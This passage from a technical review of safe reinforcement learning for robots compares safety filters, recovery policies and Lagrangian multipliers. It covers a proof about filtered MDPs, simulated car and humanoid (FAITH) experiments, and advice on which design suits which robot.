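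1. The robot never fails during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

The first part follows by induction, since the robot starts in $\Omega^*$ and each filtered action keeps it there. For the second part, the filter never changes, so the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP with fixed rules. The algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration, must still hold.

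The third part compares the best value the robot can reach from a state in each problem. Let $G(s,a)$ be the immediate reward for executing action $a$ in state $s$, plus the average discounted value $V$ of the next state. The best value is the highest $G$ among the available actions:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\,G\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\,G(s,a).$$

The left side takes the best value over all actions the task policy might propose to the filter, and the right side takes it over only the safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged. With a discount factor below 1, only one $V$ equals this best value in every state, so the two problems have the same optimal values.

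The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes, whether it is the nearest safe action or the same action every time from a recovery policy. The substitute can still affect how fast the robot learns, as with action aliasing, but the theorem covers only the final result. If the filter is too cautious, the same argument gives the best policy that uses only the actions the filter permits, which may be much worse than the best safe policy.

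Some of the assumptions, such as bounded rewards and a safe starting state, are easy to meet. Others are harder to meet on a physical robot. The dynamics must not change over time, although batteries drain and joints wear. The filter must also be perfect, but Oh and colleagues note that the standard way to compute one exactly does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. A robot arm with seven joints has 14, a position and a speed for each joint.

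The theorem also covers only zero-budget constraints, which permit no failures and are the ones a multiplier handles worst. It does not show how to keep an average cost within a budget above zero.

### Training a simulated car behind two filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tasks. In the Goal task, a small car had to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. They first trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe, then used these to build two filters.

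The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action and then up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action if the simulated car nearly stops without a violation, because a stationary car stays safe.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task, about 1.25 million steps in total. The value-based filter allowed some violations because its network was inaccurate, but fewer than either unfiltered method. The unfiltered methods were soft actor-critic, with episodes that ended at a violation, and constrained policy optimization, which had the most violations of all methods on the Goal task.

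The filters did not reduce the final reward. In the Goal task, both filtered learners did about as well as unfiltered soft actor-critic, while constrained policy optimization needed much longer training to reach a similar level. In the Circle task, the rollout-based filter led to the highest reward and the fastest learning, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

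These results fit the theorem, but the comparison leaves out the training needed to build the filter. Training the fallback policy took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal task itself, and the reported violations cover only task training. This extra training is easier to justify if several tasks share one filter. The rollout-based filter could also test each action in the same simulator the car was driving in, so its predictions were unusually accurate. The experiments did not include a Lagrangian learner.

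### FAITH: learning the filter for a humanoid

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, applied the same separation to a humanoid with 29 joints, for which nobody can compute a perfect filter. Their task policy learns with PPO from the task reward alone. A second network corrects each proposed action, much like the safety editor in SEditor, and learns to minimize

$$\lVert a_{\text{exec}}-a_{\text{task}}\rVert^2+w\,\max\big(0,\;Q_h(s,a_{\text{exec}})+\delta\big).$$

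The first term keeps the correction small. In the second, $Q_h$ estimates the worst harm that will follow even if the robot acts as safely as possible from then on, with positive values for violations, and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The weight $w$ rises on a fixed schedule to a preset maximum during training. It is not a Lagrange multiplier, but the filter still uses it to balance safety against other goals.

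The filter also has to act when no safe action exists, for example after a hard push. It then picks an action whose predicted harm is close to the minimum. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two actions, the first term of the filter's objective differs by at most $D^2$ between actions. The predicted harm is therefore at most $D^2/w$ above the minimum, provided the filter minimizes its objective exactly. For a single motor command between −1 and 1, $D$ is 2, so a weight of $w = 100$ limits the extra predicted harm to 0.04.

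In simulation, a Unitree G1 had to walk without any part of its body entering zones that represented people. A second task added a push at the start. The table compares FAITH with an unfiltered policy and a barrier filter that treats the robot as a simple moving body. Each figure comes from 4,096 attempts.

| Controller | Walking: safe attempts | Walking: return | Pushed: safe attempts | Pushed: return |
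|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier filter, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier filter, moderate setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

While walking, FAITH had about two unsafe attempts and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return. The moderate barrier filter earned the same return with about 12 unsafe attempts. After a push, FAITH's lead over the most cautious barrier filter could be due to chance, and its return was lower because the robot often fell away from the protected zone instead of trying to keep its balance.

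FAITH was also compared with a method that used a learned multiplier and no safeguard. That method's results varied widely between training runs on a simple braking task, and it had violations on a version of the Circle task, where FAITH had none. Zhang and colleagues suspect that adjusting the multiplier and the policy together made learning unstable.

The task policy must still take the filter into account when the objectives are separated. When the policy did not learn through the filter, its return on the Circle task fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and 1.6 percent of attempts became unsafe. The weight $w$ also had to be large enough. When its maximum was cut to a quarter of the usual value, almost every attempt at the braking task ended in a violation. Doubling the usual maximum kept all attempts safe and lowered the return only slightly.

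Zhang and colleagues show that Oh and colleagues' theorem would apply to FAITH if its filter were perfect, but caution that FAITH's learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the deployed controller has no guarantee. The reported safety rates also describe finished policies rather than training. The filter makes almost no corrections at first and learns partly from unsafe experience, which is acceptable in simulation but not on a heavy robot. The researchers demonstrated FAITH on the physical G1 but did not measure how often the robot was safe.

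### What the multiplier can still add

A perfect filter would keep the robot safe whatever the task policy proposed, but an imperfect filter can miss a dangerous proposal. Penalizing dangerous proposals makes them less frequent, so the filter has fewer chances to miss one. The penalty is most useful if it and the filter do not rely on the same critic, and so do not share its errors.

A multiplier helps less when the filter is too cautious, because it cannot unblock the safe actions that the filter rejects. A designer could loosen the filter and rely on the multiplier to discourage the riskier actions this lets through. This would allow more useful behavior, but also more violations while the multiplier adjusts.

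The strongest reason to keep a multiplier is to handle limits on quantities that build up gradually, such as energy use. Suppose a walking robot may use 200 watts on average. It needs 150 watts on level ground and 400 watts on stairs, where it spends a tenth of its time. Its average is $0.9\times150+0.1\times400=175$ watts, which is within the limit. A filter that limited power to 200 watts at every step would unnecessarily keep the robot off the stairs. A multiplier penalizes energy use instead, so the robot can still climb stairs when the reward outweighs the penalty.

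Some of these costs do have a point at which a filter could act. A motor has a maximum temperature, so a filter with a thermal model can reduce the torque before the motor overheats. But if the filter acts only near the limit, it may have to reduce torque in the middle of a step. A Lagrangian penalty on heat makes such emergencies rarer. Gear wear has no such point, because thousands of slightly rough movements can cause it even if none of them is dangerous on its own. This argument is based on how filters work, not on an experiment.

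Oh and colleagues' proof extends to a robot with both a perfect filter and an energy budget, although they do not discuss this case. Every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, and every policy run behind the filter behaves like some safe policy. Safe policies and filtered policies therefore produce the same behaviors, with the same rewards and energy costs, so the best safe policy within the budget is also the best one behind the filter. A Lagrangian learner can look for this policy with the filter running.

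In their review, Kushwaha and Biron also recommend a combination, with hard filters when the robot acts and soft penalties during training. In their view, hard limits suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, while soft ones suit preferences and violations the system can recover from. "Soft" includes fixed penalties as well as multipliers, so their advice does not show that the penalty has to be adaptive.

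In the studies they reviewed, barrier filters typically reduced the data needed to learn pendulum and car-following tasks by 30 to 60 percent, compared with 10 to 25 percent for added reward terms. They describe Lagrangian methods as generally less efficient because the multiplier can oscillate. But they warn that the figures are only a rough guide because the studies used different tasks and measures. They also excluded constrained learning methods that do not use a Lyapunov or barrier function, which leaves out many Lagrangian learners.

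On a physical robot, training and acting happen at the same time, so the filter has to run from the start. Muraccioli and colleagues worry that a filter added early in training might restrict exploration too much, while one added late might change little because a constraint-trained policy already avoids most violations. They leave the question to future work. In CBF-RL's simulations, a filter active from the start sped up learning, but it blocked few useful actions.

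A soft penalty is no substitute for the safeguard. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes simulated policies that choose both a control command and how long to wait before the next one. With the safeguard removed but a reward term for stability kept, the cart-pole's average wait fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds, and a measure of how far the quadrotor strayed from its target state tripled. The safeguard may not account for the whole difference, because the test also removed the penalty for triggering it.

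### Has anyone tested the two together?

Recovery RL's simulations come closest to answering this question, because they include a multiplier alone, a safeguard alone and a method with both, all with the same kind of pretrained critic. The table arranges the methods by safeguard.

| Safeguard | No multiplier | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unconstrained learner | LR |
| Rejects risky actions and draws new ones | Not tested | SQRL |
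| Recovery policy | Recovery RL | Not tested |

Measuring what a multiplier adds to a safeguard requires comparing two methods in the same row. Only the first row is complete, and the methods in it have no safeguard. Recovery RL did better than SQRL, but unlike Recovery RL, SQRL has a multiplier and a safeguard that can choose only among the task policy's own actions. A weak safeguard could explain SQRL's worse results even if its multiplier was useful.

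The uncertainty is greater because Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the multiplier's starting value for LR and then used the same value for SQRL. SQRL may need a lower value because its safeguard already prevents some violations. The da Vinci robot tests do not resolve this because they did not include SQRL.

Tests with a fixed penalty are more informative, and they suggest that the penalty helps mainly when the filter's correction is incomplete or its model is inaccurate. In CBF-RL's navigation task, where the filter calculates a complete correction, Yang and colleagues found that the penalty made almost no difference as long as the filter stayed on. In USL's running task, where the correction often stops short of a safe action, adding a penalty removed most of the remaining violations. For the simulated Crazyflie drones, stronger penalties reduced violations only when the filter's model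 was inaccurate.

A penalty therefore seems to prevent violations mainly where the safeguard fails to stop them. But these tests were all in simulation, and a fixed penalty does not have the delays and oscillations of a multiplier.

A brief search found no study, on hardware or in simulation, that compared training with an adaptive multiplier and a safeguard together, with each of them alone, and with neither. Even Cao and colleagues, who compared AutoSafe with several filters and a Lagrangian learner, did not combine these methods.

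Such a test would take 36 hours on the robot, with three sessions for each of the four combinations, and might still not settle the question. SEVI had about 15 unsafe events in each three-hour session. If a multiplier reduced this to 10, the totals over three sessions would be about 45 and 30. If the events are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

### Which design suits which robot

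A safeguard alone is the better choice if the designer only needs to prevent specific events and the safeguard will stay on the robot. A slow wheeled robot that can always stop is a good candidate. Tests should first show that the safeguard misses few dangers and does not block the task. On the candy-bag task, two of the filters that Nakamura and colleagues tested prevented every spill but usually stalled the arm. The task policy should train with the safeguard running, as in FAITH, so that it learns to work within the safeguard's limits.

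If the safeguard misses many dangers or will be removed after training, the task policy also needs a penalty for proposing risky actions. A fixed penalty weight is simpler and often sufficient when the designer can tune it in a good simulator. An adaptive multiplier makes more sense when tuning would cause repeated accidents on the robot. It should respond to the safeguard's interventions or to predicted risk, so that it does not decay while the policy is still dangerous.

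Even with an excellent safeguard, a multiplier is useful if the robot must keep energy use, wear or mild contact within a budget. The designer can update the multiplier using only the budgeted quantity and leave collisions and falls to the safeguard. Because the safeguard does not act on that quantity, it does not distort the signal used to update the multiplier.

Using a multiplier without a safeguard is reasonable in simulation, or on a light, sturdy robot that can fall dozens of times without damage. It may also be the only option at first if there is no model, backup controller or record of failures to build a safeguard from. The failures from those early runs can then be used to train a safety critic.
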